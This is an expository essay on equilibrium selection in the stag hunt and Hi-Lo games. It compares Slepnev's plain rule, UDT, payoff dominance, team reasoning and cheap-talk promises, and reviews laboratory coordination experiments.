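Slepnev objected to cooperative oracles as another top-down solution to game theory, not on technical grounds. He had been excited about reflective oracles when a colleague told him about them years earlier. But he came to think that an oracle could do better than mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma only if it had a "will of its own" and pulled the players towards Pareto-optimal outcomes. He had also been sceptical of modal combat, a project in which programs cooperate by proving theorems about each other's source code, and believed it had produced the assortment of solutions he expected. Demski also thought such an assortment quite possible, but had recently become more optimistic.

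The objection also applies to the stag hunt. If an oracle predicts that both hunters will take hares, they both do, and the prediction is correct. The players' reasoning therefore doesn't explain why they get 4 with a cooperative oracle. They get 4 because we defined the oracle to make the better prediction.

Slepnev's rule is open to a similar complaint, since it also requires players to follow the best equilibrium. But each player can apply it alone. In the stag hunt, a player could also work out which equilibrium a cooperative oracle would pick and follow it without consulting one. The oracle is harder to replace in the Schelling Pub Game, because Alice and Bob cannot work out which pub it would arbitrarily choose.

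*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure in which the players reach a Pareto-optimal outcome by ruling out the alternatives themselves. It attributes the idea to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, probably including Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski.

1. Divide all the possible combinations of strategies into small cells. For two hunters, these are the squares of a grid, with one hunter's probability of hunting stag along each side.
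2. Each player ranks the cells by their own utility at the centre of the cell. If two cells are equally good for a player, any that is better for others and worse for nobody ranks higher.
3. In each round, a random number generator divides the cells ruled out so far among the players. Each player adopts a response rule that rejects all the cells assigned to them. They may also reject further cells, starting with the lowest in their own ranking.
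4. The rounds continue until one cell is left.

Suppose that only four cells remain in the stag hunt, one near each combination of pure actions. Row can first reject the cell in which Row hunts stag alone, which is worth 0 to Row, and Column can then reject the cell in which Column hunts stag alone. Of the two remaining cells, mutual hare is worth 3 to each player and mutual stag is worth 4 to each, so one of them can reject mutual hare, leaving mutual stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who first reject being the lone cooperator can reach mutual cooperation in the same way, because the procedure doesn't require them to respond selfishly to each other's strategies.

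The players can keep rejecting cells until only one remains. Any two cells differ in at least one player's strategy, so while two or more cells remain, at least one player's strategy varies between them. That player can reject their worst remaining cell by choosing another remaining cell where their strategy is different, and adopting a rule that moves towards that strategy whenever the others' behaviour would lead to the worst cell. The random assignments ensure that this player eventually gets the chance to do so.

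The final cell is Pareto-optimal among the cells. If another cell were better for one player and worse for none, every player would rank it above the final cell, so no player could have rejected it while keeping the final one.

Demski found a flaw in this argument. The utilities at the centre of a cell only approximate the utilities elsewhere in it. Suppose the final cell gives three players utilities of 2, 2 and 3. The centre of another cell gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, and a nearby point in the real game gives them 100, 100 and 3. That point is far better for two players and no worse for the third, but the third player judges the cell by its centre and so ranks it slightly lower. The procedure can therefore miss a large improvement, and using smaller cells doesn't guarantee a fix.

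The post's author acknowledged the flaw Demski had found and proposed a weaker goal. The procedure would aim for an outcome such that no alternative would make every player better off by more than a small amount. The outcome worth 2, 2 and 3 would pass this test because the third player could not gain from any alternative. The weaker goal would also remove the need for players to break ties in each other's favour, a behaviour Demski had thought unlikely to follow from a general theory of decision.

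The flaw does little harm in a shared-utility game. All the players rank the cells identically, so an approximation error can only make them choose a cell slightly worse than the best. Such an error doesn't affect the choice between stag and hare, since both hunters gain a full unit by switching to stag together. But the procedure does not fully answer Slepnev's objection because, although the players decide what to reject, somebody still has to provide the random assignments and persuade everyone to follow the rules.

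### Work since 2018

Garrabrant planned five posts but stopped after three because a co-author was writing a formal paper. Some years later, DiGiovanni couldn't find the paper and asked in a comment on Garrabrant's introduction whether it existed. Garrabrant replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject and referred him to the 2018 write-up. The fifth post was going to cover how to measure dependence between players, which remains an open question.

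Reflective oracles have had more success. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses them to solve the grain of truth problem. A player who learns by updating probabilities will learn to predict the other players if the player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies they use. The problem is that this is difficult to arrange when the others are learning in the same way. The paper constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. Players with suitable beliefs over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria in known repeated games. In unknown games, they do so if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act on it for a while. A computer can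 approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it can't compute how close it has come.

This brings reflective oracles closer to real computation, but it doesn't solve the stag hunt, because both players hunting hare in every round is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game and the theorems don't rule it out.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical agents can then cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code or using an oracle that favours cooperation. The agents start from a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world, and a world containing similar agents is simpler to describe than one in which every agent is different. The paper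 still uses reflective oracles to ensure that the agents can have consistent beliefs about each other.

Under certain conditions, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The definition doesn't seem to exclude the worse outcome of the stag hunt. If each hunter believes the other will take a hare no matter what, both take hares, and neither sees anything that contradicts the belief.

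## Why a player might expect the others to choose stag

With a cooperative oracle, each hunter expects the other to choose stag because the oracle predicts it. Without one, a hunter needs another reason to expect this. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev first suggested that a player needs no such reason. He wrote that since everyone using UDT is an equilibrium in a shared-utility game, "you can just use it unilaterally".

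### Following the rule alone

A commenter objected, citing Psy-Kosh's charity problem, where the best plan is for every decider to say "nay", but a lone "nay" is a mistake if the others have all settled on "yea". The commenter suggested that a player still needs to assume that the others use UDT, but is justified in assuming it. Slepnev agreed that "justified in assuming" sounded right, but said he was very unsure about the idea and kept changing his mind.

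The objection is sound because the proof about the best joint plan compares it with plans in which one player does something different, so it applies only to a player whose partners are following the best plan. In the stag hunt, someone who follows the rule among hare hunters gets 0 instead of 3. Even with averaged payoffs, a lone stag hunter leaves each hunter with 1.5 instead of 3.

Slepnev defended the assumption by arguing that the other players don't have to be copies of the agent, "as long as they are rational enough and have no incentive to cheat you". The condition about cheating rules out the kind of distrust that the prisoner's dilemma creates. But taking a hare isn't cheating. A hunter may be rational and wish his partner well, and still take a hare because he expects his partner to do the same.

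Another commenter wondered whether UDT had ever assumed anything about other players. In the version he remembered, an agent's possible worlds include everything that feeds into its decision algorithm, and it makes no difference whether those worlds contain other players. Slepnev replied by contrasting two rules.

Under the self-referential rule, found in most formulations of UDT, an agent reasons about what follows from its own algorithm's behaviour. To use the rule with a stranger, a hunter would have to prove something like "if my algorithm chooses stag, this person will choose stag too", which nobody can prove about another human being.

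The plain rule is to follow the simplest equilibrium that is best for everyone, no matter how one's beliefs change during the game. A hunter can apply it knowing only the payoffs and the probabilities of any chance events. Slepnev thought that people could use this version and that doing so was individually rational.

The plain rule is easier to use because it replaces a proof with an assumption. An agent following it has to trust its partner, who may not know the rule or may have a different idea of which equilibrium is simplest. A self-referential agent doesn't need that trust once it has proved that its partner's choice matches its own.

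The proof supports the clause about changing beliefs only for events that might happen while all the players follow the plan. A best joint plan tells each player how to respond to these events, and the players shouldn't abandon it when one of them happens. If a hunter sees his partner run off after a hare, that event has probability zero under the plan, so no response to it affects the plan's expected utility. The hunter can then hunt hare too without breaking any rule that the proof supports.

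A hunter's own inclinations may give him some evidence about a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Orbell and Dawes tested the hypothesis that people often predict others' behaviour from their own, using a prisoner's dilemma that some players could decline to play. Under this hypothesis, someone who means to cooperate expects cooperation and so is more willing to play. Players who could decline earned more on average than those who had to play. Orbell and Dawes argued that the willing players were relying on their own tendencies, not on skill at reading their opponents. In a stag hunt, this habit would help two hunters who both lean towards stag, but it would also make two hunters who lean towards hare more certain to choose it.

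### Payoff dominance as a principle of rational choice

Game theorists had looked for a better reason long before Slepnev. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) sets out a traditional argument for Nash equilibrium. It supposes that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists and that all the players know it. If the theory recommends one strategy to each player, the recommendations must form an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player would have a reason to disobey the theory.

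A hunter could use a theory like this to work out what the other hunter will do. But the argument requires the theory to have a single equilibrium as its answer for each game. In the stag hunt, "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" both pass the test, so the argument doesn't settle which one to expect.

Van Damme also considers theories that may recommend several actions to each player. One such theory removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players, then repeats this with the actions that remain. The actions left at the end are called rationalizable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first round removes cooperation. In the stag hunt, no action is removed, because stag is the best reply to stag and hare is the best reply to hare. Two hunters can therefore both be rational, know that they are both rational, and still end up with one waiting for the stag while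 the other takes a hare.

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of equilibrium selection that gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so it selects stag in the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. They argued that rational players who all do better in one equilibrium than in another will recognise this common interest and act on it, and that each can expect the others to do so. They could not derive this from the assumption that each player maximises their own expected payoff, which is equally consistent with hare, so they had to add it as a separate principle about what rational players do collectively.

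Harsanyi later stopped giving payoff dominance priority. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimated the probability of each equilibrium from these measures, and selected the most probable one. In the original stag hunt, a hunter loses more by being the only one to switch from hare to stag than by being the only one to switch from stag to hare, so a theory based on the strength of incentives favours hare.

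Slepnev's plain rule is close to Harsanyi and Selten's first position, but it applies to fewer games. When two players share a utility function and have two actions each, the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant, so Harsanyi's change of mind makes no difference. It could matter in larger games, such as the one in which ten hunters share a utility function and must all take part.

Payoff dominance gives the answer most people want, but an axiom that says rational partners choose stag does little to reassure a hunter who doubts his partner, because he would need to know that his partner accepts the axiom. Harsanyi accepted it in 1988 and had given it up by 1995, so a hunter can't assume that a stranger accepts it.

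### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

The gap in best-reply reasoning is easiest to see in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Slepnev's game is Hi-Lo with prizes of 100 and 200 dollars. Neither option is safe, the players' interests don't conflict, and choosing Lo seems absurd.

A player who only looks for a best reply can't rule out Lo. Alice should choose Hi if Bob is at least 1/3 likely to choose it. To find out how likely that is, she considers Bob's reasoning and finds that he should choose Hi if she is at least 1/3 likely to. Schönherr cites Margaret Gilbert's argument that continuing this reasoning only produces more conditional conclusions. Alice chooses Hi if she expects Bob to, and she expects him to if she expects him to expect her to, and so on. The same reasoning is valid if we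 replace Hi with Lo and 1/3 with 2/3.

Alice could stop the regress by treating Bob's choice as a coin toss. Hi would then be worth 1 and Lo 1/2. Cognitive hierarchy theory starts similarly, with players who choose without thinking about their partner. Players at each higher level respond to those below them, and in Hi-Lo they all choose Hi. This may well describe how people reason. But it makes Hi the right answer only because the lowest-level players choose without thinking, and Alice may know that Bob is not such a player.

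A player could also rely on a public fact that makes one option stand out. In Schönherr's example, two friends who want to have lunch together have always met at McDonald's, although they would be just as happy at Wendy's. Each can use this precedent to predict where the other will go. But once one friend knows that the other is using the precedent to predict her choice, only his expectation matters, and the precedent is no longer a reason in itself. Schönherr compares this to learning that a chair is under a red light, which means that its red appearance is no longer evidence of its colour. He concludes that people may use a precedent only while they suspend judgement about what the others believe.

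This seems too strict, since the friend expects the same restaurant on the basis of the same precedent. But if Schönherr is right, the restriction would also apply to a player who predicts Hi because 2 is obviously more than 1.

Robert Sugden, Michael Bacharach and Natalie Gold developed an account of team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will probably do?". Team reasoning has three steps.

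1. The players regard themselves as members of a group and adopt the group's aim.
2. Each works out which combination of actions would achieve that aim best.
3. If exactly one combination is best, each player does their part in it.

In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose Hi. Neither has to predict the other to reach this conclusion, so the regress never starts. The third step needs a single best combination, so team reasoning doesn't help when combinations tie for best.

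Sugden and Bacharach disagreed about when a player should reason in this way. Sugden held that a team member has reason to do their part only if they can be confident that the others are also reasoning as a team. A player therefore still needs assurance, but now about how the others reason. Bacharach thought that people identify with a group partly because of how they see the situation, and that a strong common interest encourages them to do so. He allowed that some members might not identify with the group, and had the rest choose the plan that is best for the group given that possibility.

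We can apply Bacharach's idea to the stag hunt. Suppose that each hunter independently reasons as a member of the team with probability $\omega$ and otherwise hunts hare, and that the team's aim is the highest average payoff. If team reasoners hunt stag, the average payoff is

$$4\omega^2 + 1.5 \cdot 2\omega(1-\omega) + 3(1-\omega)^2 = 3 - 3\omega + 4\omega^2.$$

If the team reasoners hunt hare, the expected average payoff is 3, so hunting stag is the better plan only if $\omega$ is above 3/4. This is twice the threshold of 3/8 for a single hunter who has the same averaged payoffs and treats the other's behaviour as fixed. If $\omega$ is 1/2, a hunter who expects other team reasoners to hunt stag should join them, but the plan is worth only 2.5, so the team would do better if all its members hunted hare.

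A hunter who notices that he is reasoning as a team member can easily make the mistake of leaving out the cases in which he isn't. Hunting stag would then seem to be worth $4\omega + 1.5(1-\omega)$, which is more than 3 when $\omega$ is above 0.6. The deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem make the same mistake when they update on their own role and then choose as if they controlled everyone who shares it. At $\omega = 0.65$, it would lead the team to choose a plan worth 2.74 when it could have had 3. Team reasoners who may be missing some members should choose their plan the way UDT does, before learning who is on the team.

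In both team reasoning and UDT1.1, a player ranks whole plans and then carries out one part of the best plan. A UDT1.1 agent's plan covers only the choices that depend on its own algorithm, and the agent treats everyone else as part of the world. Team reasoning uses a plan for every member of the group, whatever algorithm each one uses. A team reasoner also adopts the group's aim, while a UDT agent keeps its own utility function. The plain rule covers all the players, as team reasoning does, but it applies only when they already have the same aim, so each player keeps its own utility function, as in UDT.

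| Approach | What the player ranks | What must be true of the other player | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential UDT | Ways its own algorithm might behave | Runs the same algorithm | Stag | Cooperate |
| Slepnev's plain rule | Equilibria that are best for everyone | Follows the same rule | Stag, if utilities are shared | No advice |
| Payoff dominance | Equilibria | Accepts the same principle | Stag | Defect |
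| Team reasoning | Joint plans, by the group's aim | Reasons as a member of the same team | Stag | Cooperate, if the aim is the average payoff |

All four approaches can recommend stag, but each requires something of the other player. Team reasoning is the most natural description of what two friends do in Hi-Lo. It has the same gap as Slepnev's rule when it is used to advise a hunter facing a stranger, because the stranger may not regard the two of them as a team.

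### Promises to hunt stag

In 1990, Aumann used a stag hunt with these payoffs to argue that asking the other hunter what they will do may not help a player predict their choice.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter should choose stag in this game only if the other hunter is at least 7/8 likely to choose it too. Suppose Row promises to hunt stag. If Row intends to keep the promise, Row wants Column to believe it, because Row then gets 9 instead of 0. If Row intends to hunt hare, Row still wants Column to believe the promise, because Row then gets 8 instead of 7. Row would make the promise either way, so Column learns nothing from it. Two cautious players who would have hunted hare without talking should therefore still hunt hare after promising each other to hunt stag.

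Aumann concluded that a Nash equilibrium needn't be self-enforcing. His point was that an agreement to hunt stag might not make the players any more likely to do so. Van Damme uses "self-enforcing" in a weaker sense, for an outcome from which no player has an incentive to deviate once it has been recommended to the players. The outcome in which both hunt stag is self-enforcing in this sense.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied in 1996 by distinguishing two properties of a message. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to do what it says. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when it is true. In Aumann's game, the promise to hunt stag is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accepted that this weakens the promise but still expected it to help.

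One good reason to agree with them is that if Row expects Column to believe the promise, keeping it yields 9 and breaking it yields 8. But Row does better to hunt hare if there is more than a 1 in 8 chance that Column will hunt hare despite the promise, so the promise helps only when Row is fairly sure of being believed. Aumann's argument is strongest when a player has decided on hare before speaking, while a player who is still undecided can use the conversation to decide.

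The argument also requires that a hare hunter benefit when the other player hunts stag, as in Aumann's game, where the benefit is 1. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other player does, so someone who intends to hunt hare gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag.

When the hunters share a utility function, a promise to hunt stag becomes evidence that the hunter will do so. Averaging Aumann's payoffs makes a mismatch worth 4 to both players, while both hunting stag is still worth 9 and both hunting hare is still worth 7. If Row intends to hunt hare, Row now wants Column to hunt hare too, because 7 is better than 4, and so has a reason to say "hare". Row would promise stag only if Row meant it. The same is true of any two-action game with shared utility in which both matching outcomes are better than a mismatch. Hunters who know that they share a utility function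 can therefore easily coordinate on stag by talking, and they need Slepnev's rule only when they can't talk.

In experiments, players who can talk first choose stag more often, even when their payoffs differ. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) describes the first laboratory study of the stag hunt, which Russell Cooper and colleagues published in 1992. Without communication, players overwhelmingly chose hare. When both players could announce their intentions first, about nine pairs in ten hunted the stag in the later rounds, compared with about half when only one could. Charness (2000) tested Aumann's argument directly, in games with non-binding messages. Messages worked well when the sender spoke before choosing an action and less well when the sender had already chosen. This fits Farrell and Rabin's reply, since a sender who has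 already chosen can't use the message to commit to anything.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Experiments in which players can't send messages show what strangers expect of each other when they know only the payoffs. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments in which players changed partners between rounds. Three of the experiments included a game equivalent, after a change of unit and zero point, to the one with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Of the 110 people who played it, 60% chose stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth.

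These rates are below the 75% that would justify hunting stag. Against a partner who is 60% likely to hunt stag, stag is worth 2.4 on average and hare is worth 3. But the rates are averages, and the sessions differed widely. By the eighth round, everyone was hunting stag in at least one session and no one was hunting it in at least one other, so a newcomer would have needed to know which group he was joining to choose well.

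The results can test whether a player is justified in assuming that strangers will aim for the best equilibrium. In this game, with strangers like these, the assumption was too optimistic. The results don't test UDT as a standard of rationality, because UDT is a rule for choosing given one's probabilities, not a prediction of what students in a laboratory will do. A UDT agent hunts hare if it thinks that a stranger is 60% likely to hunt stag and sees no link between the stranger's choice and its own. The same agent hunts stag if it joins a group in which everyone hunts stag. The results don't test Slepnev's basic rule either, because the experimenters paid the players separately and gave them no reason to share a utility function.

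In their own experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues had students play 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner in every round. Two players who both hunted stag always got 90 points each, and two who both hunted hare got 60 each, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied. One randomly chosen game determined each student's pay, at 35 dollars per 100 points. Seventy students took part in the main version. Averaged over all the games, 61% chose stag in the first round and 51% in the last. The table shows six of the games and how likely a partner must be to choose stag before a player should choose it too.

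| Hare hunter's payoff in a mismatch | Stag hunter's payoff in a mismatch | Threshold | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 20 | 0.38 | 73% | 91% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

As players gained experience, they chose stag more often in the last three games, where it is risk-dominant, and less often in the others. In the game with a threshold of 0.38, 91% of players ended up choosing stag. Players need almost exactly as much confidence to choose stag in that game as in the stag hunt with averaged payoffs. If people respond to a shared utility function as they do to these payoffs, two hunters with the same utility function should usually do well.

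The threshold doesn't fully explain how many people chose stag. The second game had a higher threshold than the third, yet far more people chose stag in it, perhaps because a lone stag hunter still got 40 points. Results also varied between sessions of the same game. In a game with a threshold of 0.43, more than 90% of the players in one session came to choose stag, but fewer than 20% did in another.

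Players' expectations also don't depend on the payoffs alone. Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play the same game in every round. In the game with a threshold of 0.62, the share of these students choosing stag rose to a high level with experience, whereas it had fallen to 20% among students who played that game alongside 15 other games. The researchers suspected that playing 16 games was too complicated, but complicating a single game with three more actions didn't lower the rate of stag.

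Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain why people hunt hare either. In another version of the experiment, each point added one percentage point to a player's chance of winning $35, so a player who wanted the money should have maximised expected points, however cautious they were about money. By the last round, choices in this version did not differ significantly from those in the main version in any of the 16 games. People seem to hunt hare because they are unsure what the other players will do.

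An earlier experiment by Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) varied how much a player loses by choosing wrongly. They ran 24 sessions, each with eight people and 75 rounds. Two players who both hunted stag got 45 each, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. The payoffs for hare differed between three games, but the threshold was 0.8 in all of them. If the other player hunts stag with probability $q$, the expected payoff from stag exceeds that from hare by $15(q-0.8)$, $25(q-0.8)$ or $50(q-0.8)$, depending on the game.

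| Hare's payoff against stag | Hare's payoff against hare | Advantage of stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | $15(q-0.8)$ | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | $25(q-0.8)$ | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | $50(q-0.8)$ | 53% | 31% |

The percentages come from the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, and those for the first game include a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. Players abandoned stag faster when a wrong choice reduced their payoff by more. Under a theory based only on best replies, the three games would be identical.

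But the games also differ in how safe hare is, since its payoff varies by 30 points in the first game and only 5 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the two effects. Many more people hunted hare when it became relatively safer and the loss from a wrong choice stayed the same, but increasing only that loss had no effect. The safety of hare therefore seems to have mattered more, and hare loses that safety when players share a utility function.

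People sometimes avoid an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a two-action game with such an equilibrium, in which only half the subjects chose the corresponding action. Neither Harsanyi's earlier theory nor a rule based on risk dominance would predict this.

People generally do well in Hi-Lo, but that doesn't show how they reason, because team reasoning and a best reply to a partner who chooses at random both lead to Hi. They lead to different choices in the earlier game with three buttons, where a match pays 100 on either of the first two and 80 on the third. Someone who expects a partner to choose at random should press one of the first two, because each is worth about 33 on average and the third about 27. Two team reasoners who can't tell the first two apart should press the third. Nicholas Bardsley,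 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2010) used coordination games to compare team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, and they concluded that how people reason depends on the setting. A player who wants to rely on a stranger's team reasoning therefore has to judge whether the setting encourages it.

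### Larger groups and the growth of trust

Trust is harder to maintain in larger groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that if many people must all cooperate, and each seems 50% likely to do so, "only a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this in 1990 with a minimum-effort game, a stag hunt with many players and seven levels of effort. Each player in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. A player who chose $e$ when the lowest choice in the group was $m$ earned, in dollars,

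$$0.60 + 0.20m - 0.10e.$$

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any number that everyone chooses is an equilibrium, because a player who goes up alone loses 10 cents per step, and a player who goes down alone lowers the minimum, which costs 20 cents per step and saves only 10. But a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10 cents.

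In the first round, 31% of the 107 players chose 7. By the tenth, 72% were choosing 1, and the minimum had been 1 in every group for several rounds. The players learned the minimum after each round, so a few cautious people were enough to make the others choose lower numbers. When people played the same game with a fixed partner, most pairs reached 7.

The payoffs explain much of this difference. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if somebody chooses 1. If the others choose only between these two numbers, 7 is worthwhile when the chance that all of them choose it is at least 1/2. A single partner must therefore have at least a 50% chance of choosing 7, while 14 others choosing independently must each have about a 95% chance. Size also matters among small groups. In Di Girolamo (2015), groups of three coordinated more successfully than groups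 of six over ten rounds of a minimum-effort game.

Large groups can do better if they start small. In an experiment published in 2006, Roberto Weber began with groups of two players and gradually added others until each group had 12. Some of these groups kept their minimum above 1, which no large group in earlier experiments had managed after repeated play. This worked only if newcomers had seen the results of the earlier rounds. Without that information, they had no more reason to expect high effort than members of a group that started large.

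A shared history can also help people in games they haven't played before. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had subjects play a series of similar stag hunts, and found that when a convention emerged, play converged on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, as it had in an earlier experiment. A convention that carries over from one stag hunt to the next is close to Slepnev's plain rule, except that the players have seen each other follow it.
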